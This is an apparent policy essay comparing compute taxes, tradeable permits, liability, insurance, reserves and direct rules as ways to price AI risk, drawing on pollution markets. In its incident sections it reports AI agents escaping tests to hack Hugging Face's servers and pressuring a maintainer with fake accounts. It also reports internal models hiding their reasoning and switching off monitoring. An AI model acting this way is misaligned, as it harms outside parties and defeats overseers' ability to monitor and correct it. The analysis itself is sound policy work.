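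An energy tax would be too small to affect safety. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and they estimate that answering ChatGPT queries uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The tax on those queries would be about $16 million a year, which is less than OpenAI earns in a day.

The goals of raising revenue and improving safety also conflict. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply would shrink its own base, while one that raised a lot of money would probably do little to slow AI down. A revenue tax could still help if legislators spent the money on inspectors, as Faivre and Cen suggest.

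### What happened when governments priced pollution

In 1990 the US Congress set out to halve power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and they could trade these permits with each other. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. A plant without enough permits owed $2,000 for each excess ton, many times the usual price of a permit.

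*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Trading caused only part of this fall, because rail freight had become cheaper and many plants would have switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming anyway.

The permits also treated every ton as equally harmful, although a ton did more harm in the more crowded East than in the West. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, by Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), estimates that the programme saved plants about $210 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard, but that health damage was $2.4 billion higher than it would have been without trading, because plants in the West sold permits to plants in the East.

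Sweden charges large boilers for nitrogen oxides and gives nearly all the money back. The charge began in 1992 at 40 kronor per kilogram, and each plant's refund depends on how much energy it produces. Suppose two plants produce the same amount of energy, but one emits 20 tonnes and the other 60. They pay 0.8 million and 2.4 million kronor, and each gets back half the total, or 1.6 million. The cleaner plant gains 0.8 million kronor and the dirtier one loses the same amount.

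According to the OECD, the share of Swedish plants with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% the next year. Emissions per unit of energy had roughly halved by the late 2000s. Total emissions fell much less, because the plants produced more energy and the refund gave them no reason to produce less.

The European Union's carbon market had much more trouble. A permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €30 in April 2006. The price halved within days when the first official figures showed that companies had more permits than they needed. By the end of 2007 those permits were almost worthless, because companies could not save them for the next trading period.

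The permit price recovered in 2008, but then a recession cut demand. By 2013 companies had about two billion spare permits, and the price was below €5. The EU delayed some permit auctions from 2014, and in 2019, about ten years after the recession began, it started a reserve that automatically withdraws surplus permits. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimate that, even with a weak price, the market prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 80 evaluations covering 21 carbon prices around the world and found that at least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after a correction for journals' tendency to favour striking results. The evidence did not show how much further emissions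 fall when the price is higher, which is what a government most needs to know when choosing a tax rate.

These schemes worked because regulators could measure emissions, or calculate them from the fuel, and because a tonne from one company did about as much harm as a tonne from another. This was most true of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The harm per tonne also changes little from year to year, so a government can set a price and keep it for a while.

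### Does computing resemble a tonne of emissions?

A tax on computing power charges developers the same amount for the same computation, even when their models add different amounts of danger. Suppose five developers each train a model with 10^26 operations, and each model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The first model creates a new danger. The fifth adds much less, because people who want such help can already try the other four, though it does give thieves one more model to steal, and its safeguards may be the weakest.

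A government could try to fix this by taxing only training runs larger than any before. This would aim the tax at the companies advancing the frontier if the most capable model also used the most computing, but often it doesn't, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combine scores from many tests into a single measure of capability, C, and relate it to training compute, F, as follows:

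C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computing power, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms. They estimate that k is about 0.168 and that b rises by about 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer therefore needs only about a sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

Suppose a government taxes training, and the developer of a model with a certain dangerous capability pays $180 million in tax. A year later, another developer can train an equally dangerous model and pay $30 million. The year after that, the tax is $5 million. The potential harm is the same, or greater because more companies can now afford to train such a model.

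To keep the tax at $180 million, the government would have to raise the rate sixfold every year. It would also need to know that six was the right multiple, but estimates from Ho and colleagues range from 1 to 50. If the government raised the rate sixfold but developers had become 20 times more efficient, the tax would fall to $54 million. If they had become only twice as efficient, it would rise to $540 million.

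A power plant that produces the same electricity with less sulphur has done what the government wanted, but a developer that trains the same model with less computing has cut its tax without reducing the danger, and other developers may copy the method. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. They count this as a success, which it was for energy use, but it is also a reason to doubt that expensive computing would hold back dangerous models for long.

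A defender of the tax could reply that frontier developers use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so their tax bills would not shrink. This is probably true of the leading developers, but not of companies a year or two behind them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's and New York's safety laws both use 10^26 as their threshold. A tax that started at the same level would have collected nothing on those Claude models.

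*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out its most powerful models having used more. So a small training run doesn't show that a model is safe, though a large one may still be a sign of danger.

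The formula also suggests that a modest tax would not slow progress much. If it led a developer to train with 10% less computing, its model would score about 0.018 lower. Frontier models gain about 0.55 a year, so the delay would be around 12 days. Even halving the computing would delay progress by only about 11 weeks. A tax that also covered experiments would slow progress more, because developers need computing to find better algorithms. A long delay would still require a very high tax or a strict limit.

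Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its final stage of training. A charge based on loss would not fall when algorithms became more efficient. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. A developer could avoid the charge by doing more of its training with reinforcement learning.

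### Why trading permits could make AI more dangerous

Permits fix only the total amount of computing, while the danger depends on who uses it and how. Weitzman's result that limits work better than prices when harm rises steeply therefore doesn't clearly favour permits over a tax.

Suppose a government gives each of five developers permits for 10^26 training operations. If one developer buys all the others' permits, it can train a single model with 5 × 10^26. Total computing power stays the same, but by the formula from Ho and colleagues, the new model would be about six months ahead of anything the five could have trained separately. Sulphur permits similarly moved to crowded states, but here the harm might be much more concentrated. A limit on each training run would prevent developers from pooling permits this way, though it would also give them less reason to trade.

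Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways of handing out free permits, and neither is well suited to AI safety. Under grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fixed fraction of the computing power it used in the past. A developer that used 10^27 operations might get permits for 9 × 10^26, while a new company would get none. Developers would also have a reason to use as much computing power as possible before the government chose the baseline.

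With benchmarking, the government sets an efficiency standard and gives a company more permits as its output grows. If the standard were 10^15 operations per query, a company that answered a billion queries would receive permits for 10^24 operations. This rewards efficient companies but doesn't limit the total number of operations. A developer could double its business, receive twice as many permits and expose twice as many people to any flaw in its model.

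A fixed limit on training compute could also become too loose, as the EU's limit on emissions gradually did because of a recession. Better algorithms would loosen the compute limit much faster, because after a year developers would need only a sixth as many permits to train an equally capable model.

### The safeguard under a tax, a refund and a deposit

In the invented example, the $200 million safeguard saves a developer with $20 billion of assets only $100 million a year. Suppose the government taxes all the developer's computing at a rate that raises $500 million a year, the same as the expected harm.

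If the developer uses 10% less computing power, it saves $50 million in tax. Buying the safeguard doesn't reduce the tax, just as it wouldn't reduce a reserve based on compute alone. The developer therefore still doesn't buy it, even if the total tax equals the harm.

The tax may discourage safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a developer uses 4% of its computing for systems that monitor for misuse. If that developer owed $500 million a year in tax, $20 million of it would be for those systems. A government could exempt them, but it would then have to check what the developer was running on the exempt computers.

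The government could use a refund to reward developers that have the safeguard. Suppose five identical developers each pay $500 million and the government returns the whole $2.5 billion, divided in proportion to points. Each developer gets one point, or two if an inspector confirms that it has the safeguard.

| Rivals that have the safeguard | Refund without it | Refund with it | Gain from buying it |
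|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $833 million | $333 million |
| All four | $278 million | $500 million | $222 million |

The gain is more than $200 million in both cases, so each developer buys the safeguard whatever its rivals do. Once they all have it, each gets its full $500 million back. The industry as a whole pays only for the safeguards, so the scheme might be easier to pass than an ordinary tax.

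The reward depends on the number of points and on what rivals do, rather than on the harm the safeguard prevents. If no rival had the safeguard, a developer would pay up to $433 million for it, counting the $100 million it already saves. Yet the safeguard prevents only $250 million of expected harm. The government could offer smaller rewards, but it would have to estimate the harm to set them, as it would for any other charge.

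The points also have to reflect how well safeguards work. Sweden's monitors measure nitrogen oxides directly, but an AI inspector can only give an opinion about whether a safeguard works. A developer might spend its money on whatever earned points most cheaply. Fixed discounts in a capital requirement have the same weakness, and a refund does not remove it.

If every company got the same number of points, a developer could split in two and collect two refunds. The government could prevent this by weighting the points by how much computing each developer uses, much as Sweden weights refunds by energy. But a developer with average safety would then get back all the tax it paid, however much computing it used, so the tax and refund together would reward safer computing but no longer discourage computing in general.

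Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that would remove the need to score safeguards. A developer would pay it before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. If the developer lost the deposit only in a catastrophe, it would have to be $20 billion of new money to make the safeguard worth buying, because the safeguard lowers the chance of losing it by only half a percentage point. If the developer instead lost the deposit whenever a model escaped from a test environment, and the safeguard cut the annual chance of an escape from 20% to 10%, $1 billion would be enough. As with a reserve based on near misses, the government would have to penalise concealment heavily.

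### Who reads the meter

Legislators have had trouble defining what they want to tax. Kelly's bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026), or around 1,700 words of plain English. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, while a short answer to a hard mathematical problem might count as less than one, even if it took hours of computing.

Tokens are not a standard unit either. Irwin and colleagues note that the same sentence produces a different number of tokens in different models and languages, so they would set different rates for different families of models. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids most of this problem, because a developer that understated its tokens would also have to charge its customers less. But tokens have a price only if someone buys them, and a developer may sell none when it uses a model to build its successor,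 which is the use that worries Amodei most.

The cloud company that owns the chips is often the best source of evidence on training compute. Irwin and colleagues say that large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of work. They want these companies to check AI developers' figures on the government's behalf, starting with tests that need no access to the model. If those failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the developer's systems directly. However, Google is both a cloud company and a developer, so it would be checking its own figures.

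Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log the chip-hours and purpose of all its work. Every two weeks, the developer would publish the shares of chip-hours that went to customers, safeguards and research on making models more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the developer tried hard to mislead the auditor.

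That might be accurate enough for a tax, but a developer that could hide 6% of a $20 billion computing bill from a 10% tax would still save $120 million a year. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define it crisply, and a project to make a model follow instructions better could fairly count as safety, capabilities or both. A tax on all computing would avoid this problem but would also fall on safety research.

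Anthropic has already begun some of this measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. This voluntary report is a useful trial of the method, but Anthropic pays no tax based on the figures, so the trial doesn't test whether a tax would make them less accurate. The German banks' risk estimates became less accurate only when lower estimates started to save them money.

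A precise threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would deny a tax break to AI data centres, and according to Tax Foundation, one condition for losing it is that AI makes up at least 20% of a centre's use. A company could keep the tax break by spreading its AI work over several buildings so that AI makes up only 19% of each one's use.

### Moving the computing abroad

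A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Economic Forces expects an American compute tax to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, says in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico as local opposition to American data centres grows. It concludes that the tax would weaken American leadership without slowing AI elsewhere.

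The objection that a tax would drive developers away depends on the size of the tax. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. A $180 million tax on a training run would be about 0.02% of that, and few companies would move a data centre to avoid it. But such a small tax would also do little to change what the company trains, and a tax high enough to matter for safety would give developers a real reason to leave.

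Charging when a model goes on sale would close much of the gap. The EU has started to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, and a country could likewise charge any developer that sold a model there for the computing used to train it, wherever that happened. Irwin and colleagues give a similar reason for taxing tokens where customers use them. The United States would have considerable leverage, since few developers could do without American customers. But a government with foreign chips and no wish to sell its models abroad would owe nothing. Unless the two countries shared records, a buyer would also have to rely on a foreign developer's own report of how much computing it had used.

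Carbon markets usually discourage companies from relocating by giving them free permits. This kept some factories in Europe, but it is a poor model for AI, because a government that gave its largest developers enough free permits to persuade them to stay would remove most of the reason for having permits.

### The benefits of computing to other people

Critics also argue that computing would be the wrong thing to tax even if every country taxed it. Economic Forces relies on a result from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, roughly that governments should tax what people consume and not what businesses use as inputs. Computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, so taxing it would make all of them more expensive. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Lee Lockwood compare taxing computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.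 In *Future tax policy*, Korinek makes the same distinction between productive investment and services that consumers buy. He has an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, and the company had no say in the analysis.

This argument is strong against a compute tax meant to raise revenue, but weaker against one meant to prevent harm. Diamond and Mirrlees asked how to raise money at the least cost to the economy, in a model where production does not harm bystanders, so economists who accept their result can still support a tax on factory smoke.

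Economic Forces therefore adds that computing may do bystanders more good than harm. When one company trains a model, others learn from it, and chip purchases help make the next generation of chips cheaper for everyone. If each unit of computing gave other people 3 cents of benefit and 1 cent of expected harm, the right policy would be a subsidy of 2 cents per unit. The article presents this argument cautiously, citing a general wariness of arguments from externalities and doubt that anyone knows how to design the subsidy.

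The average may not be very informative, though. A hospital that uses a model to read scans produces much of the benefit and little of the danger, while a developer that trains the first model able to design a pathogen may produce much of the danger and little of the benefit. A government could tax only frontier training, and even subsidise other computing. Economic Forces would object that every exemption invites lobbying, and that companies would relabel their computing to qualify. This matters less when only a handful of companies do the taxed activity, but a regulator that knew which training runs were dangerous could also limit them directly.

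When rivals learn from a frontier model, the spillover gives customers cheaper and better products, but it also leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Weil's example of Meta helping Chinese developers, and thereby hurrying OpenAI, is a spillover of this kind. The benefit to customers is a reason to subsidise it and the faster race is a reason to tax it, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

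## Transparency, gaming and speed compared

No government has yet required a frontier developer to insure against catastrophe, hold a safety reserve or pay extra for a dangerous training run. Any comparison of these levers therefore has to draw on experience with banks, nuclear reactors, fuel tanks and power plants, and on reasoning where that experience is no guide. The table labels a verdict "evidence" if it rests mainly on experience in other industries and "inference" if it rests mainly on reasoning.

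| Measure | Transparency | Gameability (lower is better) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Low before harm, high if a case reaches trial (evidence) | Medium, because a company can arrange to be unable to pay (evidence) | Quick if companies expect to lose, otherwise years (evidence) |
| Insurance | Low (evidence) | High with questionnaires, lower with real inspections (evidence) | Slow to set up, then yearly (evidence) |
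| Compute pricing | High (evidence) | High, because better algorithms cut the bill (inference) | Quick to set up, but does not follow the danger (inference) |
| Capital reserves | Medium (evidence) | High if developers rate themselves (evidence), medium with fixed categories (inference) | Slow to set up (evidence), but could respond to each new model (inference) |
| Direct rules | High for the rule, low for compliance (evidence) | Medium (evidence) | Months or years to write, days to stop a product (evidence) |

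### What outsiders can see

Anyone who knows the tax rate and the number of operations can work out a developer's compute tax, just as Swedish plants could work out their charge for nitrogen oxides. The tax is easy to check but doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

Insurance is the least transparent of these measures, even to insurers. Allen cites a 2025 assessment that applied the industry's nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more. The worst problem was that insurers could not see which models their clients used, or whether the safety controls clients described existed. An insurer with only five frontier developers to study could do much better, provided the law gave it access.

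Nobody can calculate what a court will award. But once a case begins, a plaintiff can obtain internal documents that few regulators see, unless the parties settle first.

Direct rules are public, but information about whether companies comply with them often isn't. California and New York keep incident reports secret. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of state attorneys general had to demand information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Companies also fight disclosure in court. Elon Musk's AI company sued over a disclosure law it called "trade-secrets-destroying", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Companies would probably object less to the disclosure a tax requires, because tax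 offices keep returns confidential, but the public would learn less from it.

Capital reserves fall in the middle. Banks publish their capital ratios, but the ratios of German banks concealed how optimistic their risk estimates were.

How easily a lever can be gamed depends largely on who supplies the measurement. The German banks supplied their own, as did the companies that filled in cyber insurers' questionnaires. Michigan's insurers could check a fuel tank's age themselves. A court measures harm that has already happened, so a developer can't lower the figure through its own reporting. Compute pricing is easy to game even when someone else measures the computing, because a year later a developer can train an equally dangerous model with about a sixth as much.

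### Two kinds of delay

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best of OpenAI's models on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). By July the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model. If a new frontier model appears roughly every three months, a yearly insurance premium would be four models behind by the time it changed. The average malpractice claim takes six years, long enough for 24 new models at that rate.

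Setting up a measure adds a separate delay. Negligence law already exists, so it avoids this delay. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, but he had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. A tax can use existing tax offices. Allen reports that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not reliably verify their clients' controls. Germany applied the Basel II capital rules eight years after regulators first proposed them.

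A measure can do well on one kind of delay and badly on the other. A compute tax could start within a year and charge for a training run the day it began, but the charge would be the same whether or not the developer had made the model safer. A reserve requirement could take years to design, but the amount required could then change with every capability test. Direct rules can bring the fastest response of any measure, but also some of the slowest. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but a legislature may need years to replace an obsolete test.

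Liability can also act faster than the courts do, provided that companies can tell roughly what the law requires.

Waiting for a slow lever can delay other measures. California first made companies report thefts of personal data in 2002. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the federal government spent years hoping insurers would collect data on cyberattacks, and a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them came only in 2022. At the same pace, a reporting law for AI would arrive after about 80 frontier models.

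### A chatbot harms a user

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Within about a month, before any court had ruled, the company had announced parental controls and was working on software to predict a user's age (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The timing fits Weil's view that the expectation of liability changes behaviour, but there is another explanation. OpenAI was trying to become a more conventional for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plans. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed out that this gave OpenAI another incentive to change ChatGPT. An official's power to object to a company's restructuring is much closer to a direct rule than to a price.

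Liability still suits this case well because there is a known victim, a record of the conversation and usually a defendant with money. States have begun to sue too, starting with Florida in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurers could also price these claims, which are frequent enough to show when an estimate is wrong.

A reserve matters most when the developer is small. If a company like Character.AI owed victims $200 million and its business sold for nothing, a $50 million reserve that went to victims before lenders would still pay them 25 cents on the dollar. A large developer can pay claims of that size without a reserve.

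A compute price would do almost nothing to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, because such a conversation uses about as much computing as one about homework. A direct rule could, within months, require age checks or referrals to a crisis line, but it would cover only precautions officials already knew about. Liability should therefore be the main lever, with compulsory insurance or a reserve for companies that could not otherwise pay damages.

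### An AI agent attacks an outside party

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

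The developer owes no damages for this near miss because it caused no harm. Even if the code had done damage, the companies and the institute could have argued for years about whose fault it was, with Anthropic blaming the test and the institute blaming the model. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that testers deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

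In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is bad for an insurer, because all its clients may have the same fault. It may also make negligence harder to prove, because a plaintiff can't point to a rival that has solved the problem.

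The Hugging Face attack is a better test of liability because it had a victim with real losses. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly admitted on July 21 that the agents were its own. A less forthcoming developer, or a criminal using a downloaded model, might never have been identified.

Hugging Face's chief executive then chose not to sue. He instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for security research, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Meeting those requests might help other companies more than damages would, but OpenAI was free to refuse. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers is also poorly placed to enforce the law against them.

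Others did sue. A September suit, reported in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), asked for a court order against further attacks, and OpenAI called it meritless. California followed on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI's admission. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the externality argument, objecting to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

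The remedies fit that argument poorly. California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An unreleased model in a test has earned little or nothing, so giving up its profits would be a small charge for a large risk. The order to change would matter more, but it would be a direct rule written by a judge. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that other major developers also face (quoted in Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Järviniemi and colleagues' results give this reply some support. If other developers share the problem, that is also a reason to prefer an industry-wide rule to a lawsuit against one company.

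A fairly simple legal duty to stop a test after any escape might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were escaping to the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The duty would have applied weeks earlier, when nobody outside the company had lost anything. An insurer could write the same condition into its policy, but it would learn of a breach only if someone reported it.

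A reserve could give the developer a reason to report. Suppose an escape that the developer reports raises its reserve by $100 million, while one that outsiders discover raises it by $1 billion. If each reserved dollar costs 10 cents a year, reporting costs $10 million a year and being caught costs $100 million. A developer that thinks outsiders have more than a one in ten chance of discovering the escape would expect to save money by reporting it. A compute price would again do nothing, because the escape uses very little computing.

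Direct rules suit this case best, but current rules don't cover much of it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and European reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

### A model nobody sells causes a catastrophe

In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is the more important point for this case.

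Suppose one of these models, which has never had a customer, spends a year doing research for its developer, then escapes and causes a pandemic. A token tax and a revenue-based reserve would have collected nothing from it. An insurer that set premiums by how widely a developer deployed its models would have charged very little. The developer would be held liable only after it had become unable to pay, and no smaller claims from injured customers would have warned it earlier. Some warning is still possible, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

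The best argument for compute pricing is that a tax on chips or training runs would apply to this model even if nothing is sold and no one is injured. The price would still have to be enormous to prevent the catastrophe, since even halving the computing for a training run would delay progress by only about 11 weeks.

Measurement may fail altogether with such a model. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent an innocent explanation for it. Boone reports that California's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI, which had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Premiums, risk weights and mandatory tests all depend on evidence that the model could corrupt.

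A cloud provider's record of chip use would be harder to falsify, as long as the model could not reach it. The Hugging Face agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, so a developer's internal log would not be enough. The provider's record would be more useful for triggering inspections than for calculating a tax. A large unexplained use of chips could prompt a visit from inspectors with the power to stop the work.

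Direct rules are therefore the main remedy, provided that they cover internal use as well as release. A reserve based on independent capability tests could add a financial reason to build fewer dangerous models. These conclusions are inferences, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. Weil adds that lawsuits and most regulation would work badly if a government nationalised frontier AI. Courts and agencies could not easily stop a project that their own government wanted to continue.

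### Moving abroad

A tax on computing, an insurance requirement and a safety test can each apply wherever a developer sells its model, so a developer would not avoid them by moving its computers abroad.

In principle, a developer can be held liable wherever its victims are, but the victims still have to collect the money. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim didn't go ahead, but it would have raised questions about which country's courts and law applied, even though OpenAI is rich and based in a friendly country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. A simpler remedy would be to require foreign developers to deposit money or buy local insurance before they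 sell anything, so that victims would not have to pursue them abroad.

None of this works for a model that nobody sells. Only the government of the country where the developer trains or runs the model can charge for it directly or shut it down, and the developer could choose a lenient country.

### Releasing the weights

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody then sells tokens, so there is little to tax. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies or take them back. A small company or criminal that runs a copy may have no assets worth suing for. Weil thinks a developer such as Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of its model, but Tran considers the duties of a foreign developer of open models unsettled.

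Annual insurance works particularly badly for open-weight models. Suppose an open model causes $50 million of expected harm a year for five years, until better models replace it. A one-year policy would charge the developer $50 million and then expire, so the developer would pay nothing for the remaining $200 million of expected harm. The premium, deposit or tax would have to be charged on the day of release and cover all five years.

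Direct rules, such as required tests, can help only before an open model is released, because a government can't recall the files afterwards. Even Weil, who generally prefers liability, accepts that open models may need some direct regulation.

Charging heavily for openness would also have drawbacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its servers, commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't distinguish investigation from hacking. The company instead used an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and helped contain the breach. A charge should therefore depend on what the model can do in independent tests, including with its safeguards removed, and not on openness alone.

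### Splitting the company

In the invented example, the $200 million safeguard cuts expected losses by $100 million a year for a developer with $20 billion of assets. If the developer moved the system into a subsidiary with $100 million of assets, and courts respected the separation, the saving would fall to $500,000 a year.

There is good evidence that companies respond to such protection. American plants polluted more after the Supreme Court shielded their parent companies from some clean-up costs. Companies can also split up to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain size. SB 53 deals with this by adding affiliates' revenue to a company's own, and a reserve or insurance requirement could do the same.

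Affiliates are easier to define than partners, though. A developer might license its model to an independent laboratory, pay the laboratory to run dangerous experiments and keep the right to use the results. Lawmakers could make whoever pays for a training run responsible for the charge, much as a parent company is liable for a site it runs itself.

### Lobbying over the rate

An economic lever gives lobbyists a number to try to reduce. Cutting a $500 million annual charge by a tenth would save one developer $50 million a year, while the people exposed to the extra risk might never hear of the change. Often the amount shrinks in real terms without any lobbying. Texas last revised its drilling bonds in 1991, and inflation has eroded their value since.

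Direct rules also contain numbers that can become outdated. A training threshold of 10^26 operations exempts increasingly dangerous models each year as algorithms improve. Legislators could make thresholds and rates expire unless renewed, or have them adjust automatically by a formula, though lobbyists would then fight over the formula.

Negligence law is much harder to block than new liability, because courts apply it unless somebody passes a law to weaken it. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made some developers liable for harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law he signed a year later does not focus on liability. Taxes, reserves and compulsory insurance can be blocked in the same way, because each requires a vote that developers can try to prevent.

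### Measures that strengthen each other

Insurance depends on liability. A company that will never have to pay for harm to strangers has no reason to insure against it, and an insurer would face no claims for that harm and so has no reason to help prevent it. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objecting to a suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

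Insurance and reserves help liability in return by making sure that victims can collect. This works only if lenders can't take the reserve first.

The same inspection can help set several charges. In nuclear power, the industry's own inspectors influence the premiums that its mutual insurer charges. AI inspectors with a legal right of access could likewise give insurers their findings, set reserve categories and check compliance with safety rules. This would cost less than three separate inspections and make it harder for a developer to tell each body something different. But one inspector's mistake could then make the premium, the reserve and the regulator's decision all wrong, so a second team should repeat a sample of the tests.

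Reporting rules also help insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect better data on AI failures only if regulators require companies to report them, because companies have a strong incentive to hide their failures.

### Measures that work against each other

The clearest conflict is legal protection for certified developers, which weakens the threat of damages that both liability and insurance depend on. The cap on liability for nuclear accidents has a similar fault. To reward certification, a government could instead reduce the capital reserve a certified developer must hold. Victims would keep their right to sue, so the developer would still risk having to pay damages.

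Lawsuits also discourage companies from recording their mistakes. OpenAI published an account of its missed warnings in August 2026, and California's complaint in November quoted other safety findings that the company had disclosed. The state was entitled to use them, but lawyers at other developers may now advise against putting such findings in writing, much as lawyers for hacked companies learned to ask investigators not to write final reports. Compulsory disclosure would help, because a developer that stayed silent would face a penalty as well as a lawsuit over the incident.

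Finally, several levers can charge a developer for the same harm. The safeguard in the invented example prevents $250 million of expected harm a year and saves the developer $100 million in expected liability. If the developer must also hold a reserve of ten times expected harm, and each reserved dollar costs 10 cents a year, the safeguard saves another $250 million by shrinking the reserve. The developer would then pay up to $350 million a year for a safeguard that prevents $250 million of expected harm. With a reserve of six times expected harm, the total saving would be $250 million, equal to the harm prevented.
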